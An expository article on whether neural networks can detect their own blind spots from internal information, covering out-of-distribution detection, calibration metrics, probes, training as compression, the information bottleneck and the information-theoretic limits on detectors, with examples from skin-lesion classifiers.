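# Whether a neural network can detect its own blind spots from the inside

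## What a blind spot is, and what counts as looking from inside

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Once trained, it returns an answer for any input in the right format, even one unlike all of its examples, usually with a number that serves as its confidence. A blind spot is a kind of input for which the network gives wrong answers with high confidence. Researchers have been building automatic detectors for untrustworthy answers since about 2016. Many of these use only the network's own outputs, intermediate calculations and weights.

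Take a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Doctors often draw on the skin in ink to mark the site of a biopsy, and the ink can go along with the diagnosis. In the training set that *Global Saliency* (2019) describes, ink appeared in 48% of the images of ordinary moles and in 76% of those of actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch. A developer may therefore train on ink-free images only, to keep the network from using ink as a shortcut, and then the first inked photograph in the clinic is something it never met. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers this way and found accuracy about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and about 9 points lower on images with black ink. (Some of that fall may come from the lesions and not the ink, since doctors mark the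 ones they are worried about.)

Confidence may not fall when accuracy does. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, ran a similar test with rulers instead of ink. They trained on skin images without rulers, tested on 250 images with one, and then painted over each ruler with skin from the same photograph to see how it had affected the result. Confidence on some of the ruler images was as high as on familiar images, and some diagnoses changed once the ruler was gone. One explanation they offer is that a foreign object can resemble an intensity pattern that happened to go with one diagnosis in the training data.

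### From an image to a probability

An image enters the network as a long list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its list by weights, adds the products up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list on. The numbers in these lists are activations, and the whole list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The last layer turns the final representation into one score per class, a logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

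p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With a logit of 3 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign", the probability of "malignant" is 20.1 / 21.1, or about 95%. A classifier's stated confidence is normally the largest probability it assigns. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text in the same way, though it can also output a confidence in words.

Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the classes the developer chose, so no probability is left for "none of these". The 95% above is the probability of malignant rather than benign. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can label it a cat or a dog with high confidence, although it looks like neither.

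### Familiar, unfamiliar and blind

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. An OOD input is near-OOD if it resembles the training data, as an inked lesion does, and far-OOD if it doesn't, like a photograph of a truck given to the lesion classifier. Researchers also distinguish covariate shift, where the input looks different but the correct answer is still one of the network's labels, from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the network has no label for.

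These definitions are less precise than they sound. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the data determines at which step the images left the distribution, so experimenters mostly just stipulate that the held-out test images are familiar and that images from some other collection are unfamiliar.

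One kind of blind spot is an error that a model makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls these errors unknown unknowns, and calls low-confidence errors known unknowns. Its example is a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in training, so the model may learn only colour. It would then label every white dog a cat with high confidence.

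A blind spot is a recognisable kind of input, such as white dogs, on which a classifier makes confident errors far more often than its confidence figures imply. A single confident error does not establish one. As *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out, a classifier whose confidence figures are exactly right will still be wrong on 5% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) provides a recent example. It tested Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on degraded pictures. In severe low light, the model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, while the confidence it stated in words changed by 0.029.

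### How to score a detector

A detector is a rule that turns the available information into a score for "this input is unfamiliar" or "this answer is wrong". Suppose a network labels 100 images, gets 20 of them wrong, and a detector rates each answer as high, medium or low in suspicion:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong answers | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 80 right answers | 8 | 24 | 48 |

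The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here the AUROC is about 0.85.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of right answers that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the wrong ones. To catch 19 of the 20 wrong answers, the user has to flag both "high" and "medium", which also flags 32 of the 80 right answers, a rate of 40%. So a detector with a respectable AUROC may still raise more false alarms than true ones. Papers on OOD detection often count familiar inputs as the positives instead, so the statistic measures the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. For detectors that use only the logits, Li, Lu and colleagues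 found an average above 60% across 14 image models.

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration and a high AUROC are separate properties. If the network in the example stated 80% confidence for each of its 100 images, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 because the 20 wrong answers would have the same confidence as the 80 right ones.

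### Novelty and error

Detecting that an input is new and detecting that the answer is wrong are different tasks, and much of the literature has used the former as a stand-in for the latter. All four combinations occur in the CIFAR-10 brightness test of Guérin and colleagues:

| Input | Answer | Example | Ideal novelty detector | Ideal error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | Accepts | Accepts |
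| Familiar | Wrong | An unaltered photograph of a frog, given another label | Accepts | Flags |
| New | Right | A heavily brightened cat, still labelled "cat" | Flags | Accepts |
| New | Wrong | A brightened ship, labelled "plane" | Flags | Flags |

Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which was given the true familiar-or-new labels, and counting how many of the network's errors it caught. In the 18 tests where the new images came from unknown classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The detector did worse with altered images and with adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to cause an error).

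Even 93% makes novelty detection look better than it is, because the figure depends on how many new inputs the experimenter mixes in. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors are on familiar ones. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy makes about 600 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the experimenter adds 100 images from unknown classes, all of which the classifier must get wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches only 100 of the roughly 700 errors.

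Real detectors show the same split. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested 16 of them on detecting novelty and on detecting error. One was the Mahalanobis score, which is the distance from an input's activations to the nearest class centre, scaled by the spread of the training data. On breast ultrasound images, where the unfamiliar feature was a written annotation, it had an AUROC of 0.77 for novelty and 0.53 for error. The largest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.56 for novelty and 0.66 for error. Neither score was good even at its better task, and each was close to chance (0.5) at the other.

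One response is to keep two scores, one for how familiar the input is and one for how confident the prediction is. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. This gave clear gains on out-of-distribution images far from the training data, but little on those near it. They also found that improving one score can damage the other. A training method that splices images together made a classifier better at rejecting handwritten digits but worse at ranking its errors below its correct answers on familiar photographs.

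### Noise, missing data and bits

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world. For example, a blurred photograph may fit two diagnoses, and more training data would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well but give different predictions for the new case.

Entropy measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to report an outcome, given the probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95-to-5 prediction has about 0.29 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. The mutual information between A and B, written I(A;B), is how much learning B reduces the entropy of A. Suppose half of a network's answers are wrong. A detector that flags exactly the wrong ones provides 1 bit per answer about whether the answer is wrong. A detector that flags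 right and wrong answers at the same rate provides 0 bits, and Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) note in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that no method can then use it to reduce the uncertainty.

With these two quantities the kinds of uncertainty separate exactly. Let Y be the label, and let Θ stand for the weights, spread over all the settings that the data leave open. Then

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + I(Y;Θ)

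where the first term on the right is aleatoric and I(Y;Θ) is epistemic. Take two candidate networks. If both say 50-50, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one says 99% benign and the other 99% malignant, the average is again 50-50 and the total again 1 bit, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. Now let both say 99% benign about a malignant lesion. Both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero, and this is the blind spot.

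Neither kind of uncertainty measures novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues found that models are about as uncertain on familiar photographs containing several labelled objects as on images from unknown classes. Using uncertainty to separate the two groups gave an AUROC of only around 0.6. They also point out that with unlimited training data, the weights would be fully determined and epistemic uncertainty, I(Y;Θ), would be zero for every input, even an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. In a small experiment with three classes, epistemic uncertainty got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they added familiar data.

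### What counts as inside

Inside information is anything that can be computed from the input and the network's own weights. Everything else is outside information, including other models, retrieved documents, new labels and records of past errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues, for example, use outside information. Their method groups a model's confident answers by similarity, then asks an oracle, such as a human labeller, for the true labels of a limited number of them, because the confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong.

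The final probabilities are the easiest inside information to get. In the ruler experiment, the largest probability had an AUROC of 0.49 for detecting the ruler, no better than guessing, and 0.64 for detecting a wrong diagnosis.

A detector can also read the network's activations. The logits are computed from the last hidden layer, so that layer contains all the information in the probabilities and possibly more. On the same ruler images, the Mahalanobis score applied to an early layer reached 0.77 for novelty. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists a system's internal representation as a separate thing to monitor, alongside its input and output. An image can look valid and produce a confident prediction even when the activations lack the runway features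 that the prediction normally relies on.

Some methods look further inside the network, at its gradients and weights. A gradient measures how much the output, or the loss, would respond to a small change in each weight. The GradNorm method uses the gradient's size as a score. For the rulers, it gave 0.49 and 0.64, the same as the plain probabilities.

A detector can also draw repeated samples, either by running the network many times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) or by asking a language model the same question several times and comparing the answers. Anthony and Kamnitsas used 100 dropout runs and again got 0.49 and 0.64. They tested only one small image network, so their result is weak evidence about sampled text. They also count ensembles of separately trained networks as internal, but under the definition above an ensemble uses outside information, because its other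 members are other models.

More access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better detector. In the low-light test of *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Qwen2-VL's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well when the images were less damaged. In severe darkness, its confidence changed by only 0.057 while accuracy collapsed, and the error bars on its AUROC included 0.5, which is chance level.

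The last level is a head or probe trained on labelled errors. A head is an extra output, such as one that predicts the network's own loss. A probe is a small classifier that takes a trained network's activations as input. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the probe takes a language model's hidden states up to some step of its reasoning and outputs a probability that the final answer will be correct. Once trained, the probe needs only those hidden states.

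This is a border case because the probe reads information from inside the model but was trained on answers that somebody outside it had marked right or wrong. Two probes in the same study read the same hidden states of the same model, yet ranked two types of failed reasoning in opposite orders, so the hidden states alone did not determine the ranking. The different labels used to train the probes may have contributed to the reversal, but the probes also differed in several technical settings.

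Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three kinds of information: what a system contains, which an examiner could recover from its internal states; what it uses in keeping or dropping a conclusion; and what is available to its assessment of itself. A successful probe shows that the network contains a signal about its errors, but not that the network uses it. The examiner also needs labelled errors, in addition to the activations, to find which direction in the activations to read.

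## How training compresses data, and what its errors are

A probe can only find what is still in the activations, and by that point information has been lost twice. The first loss happens in training, which fits a fixed number of weights to a much larger body of examples. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. The second loss happens every time the network runs, because it may give different inputs the same representation, or nearly the same one.

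A lossless format such as ZIP returns the original file exactly, while a lossy one such as JPEG or MP3 returns an approximation. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin compares a network's training objective to the rule that determines what a lossy format drops. An MP3 encoder drops sounds that people can't hear, and training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) tends to drop whatever doesn't help with that prediction.

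### Prediction loss as code length

During training, a language model's error on a token is its prediction loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. If the model were used to compress the text, the token would take up that many bits in the compressed file.

Arithmetic coding turns the model's probabilities into a file. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the actual token's share, divides that in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. The final interval is as wide as the probability of the whole text, p(x), so specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂ p(x) bits. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every token.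 As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, the expected code length is therefore the same quantity as the training loss.

Some of that length is unavoidable because the text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the model's error. Suppose a source produces the letters A and B equally often, but a model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. Each A then takes 0.15 bits to encode and each B takes 3.32 bits, an average of 1.74 bits per letter. With the right probabilities, the average would be 1 bit, so the model's error is 0.74 bits per letter.

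Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, studied language models as lossless compressors of this kind. The coder returns the text exactly however bad the model is, since bad predictions only make the file longer. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, claim that training is itself a lossy compression of the training data. Both claims can be true of the same model, because it can encode a page it has never seen exactly and still have lost most of the details of the pages it trained on.

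### How much the weights can store

Code length can also measure how much a model has stored. Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token has 11 bits of entropy, so a sequence has 704. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only if its weights contain information about that sequence. If the code length after training is 200 bits, the model has stored 504 bits about the sequence.

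In models with 100,000 to 20 million weights (parameters), the total number of stored bits grew with the size of the training dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added precision stored no data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of information per parameter. Each biography gave randomly chosen facts about a made-up person, such as a birth date, university and employer. The facts about each person, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits. They used a model's loss on the names and facts, ignoring the rest of each sentence, to calculate how many bits it had stored. Reaching 2 bits per parameter required 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100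 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit.

Morris and colleagues say that the lower estimate came "via quantization", which means rounding the weights to fewer bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss of models trained in 16-bit precision, and only rounded the weights afterwards to see whether the knowledge survived. The more likely reasons for the gap are in the design of the two experiments, though this is an inference:

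- With random tokens, every stored bit counts. With biographies, only the names and facts count, although the model also uses some of its weights to learn how the sentences go.
- The biographies state the same fact in many different wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li checked that the model could later answer questions about it. Storing a fact in that form may take more room than storing one fixed string.
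- Morris and colleagues trained for much longer. Their million steps of 2,048 sequences would show each sequence in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times.

Training length affects such measurements. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the random-token method on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000.

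*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but other set-ups give results well outside it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small models to memorise one random label per short input and found only about 0.785 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. In their experiments, the width a model needed to memorise a set of random facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the linear results of earlier work to short training and limited tuning. But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and grows with the number of facts. Their result is therefore consistent with a roughly fixed number of bits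 per parameter across the whole model.

These disagreements are too small to change the conclusion that a model can store only a small fraction of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model in the 7-terabyte example could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the text's raw size, though this estimate extrapolates from models at least 400 times smaller. The space for arbitrary facts is smaller still, by orders of magnitude according to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), partly because structured knowledge takes up much of the capacity.

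Morris and colleagues also studied real text, which does have patterns. As the dataset grew, models stored details of individual passages until they ran out of capacity. After that, they stored less about each passage and more about what the passages had in common. On large enough datasets, a test that used the loss to guess whether a passage had been in the training set did little better than chance. So a low loss may show that a passage resembles the training data, but not that it was in the training set.

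### Rate, distortion and the information bottleneck

The theory of the second compression, from input to representation, starts with Claude Shannon's work on lossy codes. Rate-distortion theory asks how few bits a compressor has to keep if its average error may not exceed some limit D:

R(D) = the smallest I(X;X̂) for which the average distortion between X and X̂ is at most D

Here X is the original and X̂ is the copy rebuilt from the compressed version. An exact copy of a long series of fair coin flips needs 1 bit per flip. If 11% of the flips in the copy are allowed to be wrong, half a bit per flip is enough, provided the compressor encodes long runs of flips together.

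The result depends on how one measures distortion. For an image compressor, it could be the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, which is a reconstruction error. A classifier only has to predict a label, not rebuild its input, so it can drop any detail irrelevant to the label without increasing its prediction loss.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 2000, builds this into the objective. It looks for the representation Z of an input X that minimises

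I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where Y is the target, such as a diagnosis. The first term is the number of bits Z keeps about the input, and the second rewards the bits it keeps about the target. The number β sets how much a bit about the target is worth.

Suppose a lesion is benign or malignant with equal probability, and half of the photographs show ink that has nothing to do with the diagnosis. If nothing else varies, X has 2 bits of entropy and Y has 1, and Z could keep any of the following:

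| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion type and ink | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Lesion type only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Ink only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is below 1, keeping nothing gives the lowest value. When β is above 1, it is best to keep the lesion type and drop the ink.

As β goes to zero, only the penalty for keeping bits remains, and the optimal representation maps every input to a single point. As β goes to infinity, that penalty becomes negligible, and Z keeps everything X reveals about Y, so I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y). Conklin and colleagues call this the lossless case, but it is lossless only with respect to the target, since keeping the ink doesn't improve the objective even at a very high β.

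### Measuring the compression in language models

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks train in two phases: the representation first gains information about the target, then loses information about the input that the prediction doesn't need. Conklin and colleagues looked for these phases in OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. Their paper's subtitle describes training as lossy compression, but they measured the activations, not the number of bits stored in the weights.

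Their estimator works as follows:

1. Run 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, through the model and take the activation vector of each token at each layer.
2. Scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Choose 100 random directions and measure how closely each vector points along each of them. A softmax turns the 100 similarities into shares that add up to 1.
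4. Average the shares over all tokens, calculate the entropy of the result at each layer, and divide by the highest possible entropy, log 100. The average over layers is H(Z), a number between 0 and 1.
5. Do the same separately for the tokens with each label x, such as all occurrences of the word "bank". The mutual information is I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X=x).

If the vectors for "bank" all point in about the same direction while vectors in general point in many different directions, the label explains much of the variation and I(X;Z) is high. For I(Y;Z), the labels are instead the tokens that follow.

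In OLMo2 7B, information about the output rose early in training. Information about the input began to fall slowly around the time the loss began to flatten. With single tokens as labels, the model kept its information about the output during this second phase, as the theory predicts. With longer labels, it lost some information about both the input and the output. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved much like the 7-billion one, but the 1-billion model completed the first phase and then moved slowly away from the optimum.

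Size may not be the whole explanation. The models in Pythia, an older family, were all trained on the same amount of data, about 7.5% of what the smallest of these OLMo2 models received. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed its representations, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding them late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained, and that how large a model must be to compress depends on how complex its data is.

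How close any of these models came to optimal compression is less certain. Finding the exact optimum required too much computation, so Conklin and colleagues used the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) instead. By the data processing inequality, a representation that depends only on X can't contain more information about Y than about X, so the true optimum can't lie above this line, though it may lie below it. This argument requires X to be the whole input, but the texts run to as many as 512 tokens and the labels cover at most four, because longer sequences recur too rarely to give reliable estimates. The representation also depends on the earlier tokens that the label leaves out, so the inequality doesn't strictly apply to the measured values. Some of the four-token estimates do fall above the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise and sparse data. The results support a claim about short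 contexts, which is much weaker than the paper's claim that language models learn an optimal compression of the internet.

Conklin and colleagues also examined how properties of 47 models' representations correlated with the models' combined scores on six benchmarks. Preference information, meaning how much the representation reveals about whether raters preferred or rejected a response, had the strongest correlation (r = 0.76). Closeness to the line had a weaker correlation of 0.52. The 0.76 is therefore evidence about which information survives compression, not about whether the compression is optimal. It may also be inflated, because the preferred responses were often more correct and most of the benchmarks test correctness. The 47 models also came from only six families, so they are not independent cases.

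### The dispute over the bottleneck

The two-phase account was already controversial for much smaller networks. As Conklin and colleagues summarise it, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in simple feed-forward networks in 2017. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the compression phase can result from the type of non-linear function the network uses. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks don't necessarily need to compress to generalise.

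Mutual information is hard to define usefully for a deterministic network, one that always gives the same representation for the same input. Suppose such a network maps 1,000 equally likely images to 1,000 different vectors. Each vector identifies its image, so the mutual information between image and vector, I(X;Z), is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. It stays the same even if training moves the vectors until they almost touch. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is typically infinite. Either way, it doesn't measure the gradual compression that the theory describes.

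Researchers get around this by sorting the vectors into bins and treating all vectors in a bin as equal. The measured information then falls as vectors move closer together, by an amount that depends on the bins. An activation function that flattens out at its extremes can push many activations into the same end bin, which looks like compression whether or not the network has become better at its task.

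Conklin and colleagues' method uses 100 random directions as a softer kind of bin. Using 50 instead changed the values but not the two-phase pattern, which suggests that the pattern doesn't result from choosing 100. The safest interpretation is still that the vectors for different inputs cluster, coming to point in more similar directions. Whether the differences between those inputs are lost in practice depends on how finely a later layer, or a detector, can distinguish the vectors.

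### What the training objective leaves open

The usual training objective doesn't mention mutual information. For a classifier, it is the average prediction loss over the n training examples:

L = (1/n) Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The average loss can be low even when the network makes large errors on rare inputs. If the loss is 10 bits higher than it could be on one kind of example, and that kind makes up one in a million, the average rises by only 0.00001 bits. A kind of input that never occurs in training adds nothing to the training loss. Two classifiers trained on images without ink can therefore have the same training loss and give opposite diagnoses for an inked lesion. Testing them on held-out images from the same collection wouldn't reveal the difference, because those images have no ink.

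Conklin makes the same point about audio. An MP3 encoder would probably discard the only sound in a recording of a dog whistle, because its designers built it for human hearing. But errors on new inputs can be small. Cho's *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?* describes lossy compression as a mismatch between the true distribution and the compressed one. This mismatch can make a model lose things that do occur or produce things that don't, but it also lets a language model give a high probability to a good sentence it has never seen. Training reduces the average error on the training examples, but the objective doesn't determine the error on inputs unlike them.

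## Why a detector cannot use information the network has discarded

A detector that reads a skin-lesion classifier's activations can detect ink on a photograph only if the ink changes those activations. If the network gives a lesion with ink the same representation as one without, no calculation on that representation can tell them apart. This limit follows from a theorem about information, so a better detector design can't overcome it.

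### The data processing inequality

Let S record whether an input is familiar or unfamiliar. Let X be the input and Z the representation that the network computes from X. The network gets no hint about S except through X, so the three form a chain, S → X → Z. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X)

Because Z is computed from X, the pair (X, Z) contains exactly as much information about S as X alone, which is I(S;X). That information also equals I(S;Z) plus whatever X adds about S once Z is known. The added amount can't be negative, so I(S;Z) can't exceed I(S;X). *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a step from Z to the feature that the detector calculates. Each step can lose information about S but can't restore what an earlier step lost.

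If familiar and unfamiliar inputs have exactly the same distribution of representations at some layer, any score computed from that layer also has the same distribution in both groups. A random unfamiliar input is then as likely to score higher than a random familiar one as lower, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true of scores computed from any later layer that depends only on this one.

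Partial overlap gives a softer limit. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of representations. At every threshold, the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector flags can exceed the share of familiar ones by at most δ, and it follows that

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2

With δ = 0.1, no detector on that layer can exceed about 0.6.

The argument also applies to errors if S records whether the answer is right. But it limits only detectors that read Z or something computed from it. A detector that uses gradients for an early layer's weights also draws on that layer's activations, and one that reads the raw input is not limited this way.

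### Two features, one of them irrelevant

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example. Each input has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise, so the best possible classifier ignores x₂. The paper then considers what should happen when x₂ is 1,000.

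A much smaller shift makes the point. Suppose unfamiliar inputs differ only in that x₂ has a mean of 10, which is ten standard deviations away:

| What the detector reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | almost exactly 1 |
| x₁ only | 0.5 |
| x₁ + 0.1·x₂, with the direction of the shift known | 0.76 |
| x₁ + 0.1·x₂, with the direction unknown | 0.63 |

In the third row, the representation has a variance of 1.01, and the shift raises its mean by 1. The difference between a random unfamiliar value and a random familiar one is therefore normal with mean 1 and variance 2.02, so the unfamiliar value is larger 76% of the time. If the direction of the shift is unknown, the detector has to flag values far from zero on either side, and the unfamiliar value is farther from zero only 63% of the time.

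Whether the missing information matters depends on what x₂ is. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that if the features are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about a very abnormal x₂, but if x₂ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The training data can be identical in both cases, so the data alone can't determine which differences a detector should report.

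### Label blindness

In that example, the labels decide what the network keeps. Many detectors do without labels. They use self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a surrogate task that needs no human labelling, such as working out how far someone has rotated an image. The detector then looks for unusual representations. Yang and colleagues, in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this must fail under four assumptions:

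1. The input consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
2. The answer to the surrogate task depends only on x₁.
3. The class labels, which define what counts as familiar, depend only on x₂.
4. Training finds a representation that is sufficient for the surrogate task and minimises the information bottleneck objective.

"Sufficient" means that the representation keeps everything the input reveals about the task. The conclusion is that the representation contains no information about x₂, and therefore none about the labels, a condition called strict label blindness.

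The proof compares all the sufficient representations, which contain the same amount of information about the surrogate task. The part of the objective that rewards this information is therefore equal for all of them, and their objective values differ only because of the number of bits each one keeps about the input. For a deterministic network, this number is the entropy of the representation, so the best choice is the sufficient representation with the lowest entropy. A representation that depends only on x₂ can't solve the task. One that depends on both parts keeps bits about x₂ that the task doesn't require, so another sufficient representation has lower entropy. The best representation therefore depends on x₁ alone.

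A lemma shows that selecting training images by class doesn't change the distribution of x₁, because x₁ and x₂ are independent. A developer therefore can't remove the blind spot by choosing different familiar classes.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues built what they call an adjacent OOD benchmark. They took a dataset of similar-looking classes, hid a random quarter of the classes during training and checked whether a detector could pick out images from the hidden quarter. They did this three times each for seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 dishes of food. The average AUROCs were:

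| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, largest softmax probability | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SimCLR (matches two altered copies of an image), distance to nearest neighbours | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Rotation prediction, distance to nearest neighbours | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion model that fills in masked parts of the image | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CLIPN (pretrained on captioned images), best variant for cars and food | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

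The SimCLR detector was close to chance on hidden facial expressions but had an AUROC of 0.997 when the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. A benchmark that uses only obviously different images would miss this weakness. CLIPN's results fit the same explanation, since its pretraining captions often named makes of car, but many pictures captioned "angry" showed no face. Training with labels didn't solve the problem either. When the classifier trained with labels was set to accept 95% of familiar faces, it also accepted 88% of the faces with hidden expressions.

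How far does the theorem reach beyond its assumptions? Real features are seldom fully independent. Yang and colleagues extend the result with Fano's inequality, which turns missing information into a minimum error rate. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, a detector's error rate e must satisfy

H(e) ≥ 1 − I(S;Z)

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With zero bits, half of the detector's verdicts are wrong. With 0.1 bits, at least 32% are. So near-independence is almost as bad as independence, but nobody can read the amount of dependence off a dataset in advance.

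The fourth assumption is more doubtful. Yang and colleagues support it with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that deep networks compress, which other researchers dispute. The step from familiar classes to hidden ones also has a gap, because the objective counts only the bits used on training images. A network could ignore every difference among the six expressions it trained on and still react strongly to the seventh. It would score just as low on the objective and be an excellent detector. The proof therefore guarantees failure on hidden classes only if one also assumes that a network which ignores a feature in training will keep ignoring it outside the training range. That is often reasonable, since weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks weights that don't help reduce the training loss.

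A detector can do badly because the network has discarded the information or because the detector's score doesn't reflect information that is still there. The low scores in the table are consistent with both explanations. A probe trained on labelled expressions could distinguish them.

### Labels can cause the opposite blindness

A network trained to tell one X-ray finding from another does not need the features that all X-rays share. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this in a second theorem. The theorem concerns single-domain datasets, in which all classes come from one visual setting, such as X-rays or satellite images. If the features that mark the setting are independent of those that mark the class, the smallest representation sufficient for predicting the class contains no information about the setting.

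Detectors for narrow classifiers can fail to flag images very different from the training data, possibly because the classifier has discarded the information that would distinguish them. With models trained on medical images, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

This is a bad result, but it also shows the collapse was incomplete. With zero information, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would accept 95% of the digits too. On average, a fine-tuned image network in the paper's benchmark let through 38.9% of images from foreign domains and 61.8% of images from unseen classes within its own domain. It was therefore better at detecting foreign domains, which should be impossible according to the theorem. The paper's word "inevitably" applies to an idealised optimum, not to the trained networks.

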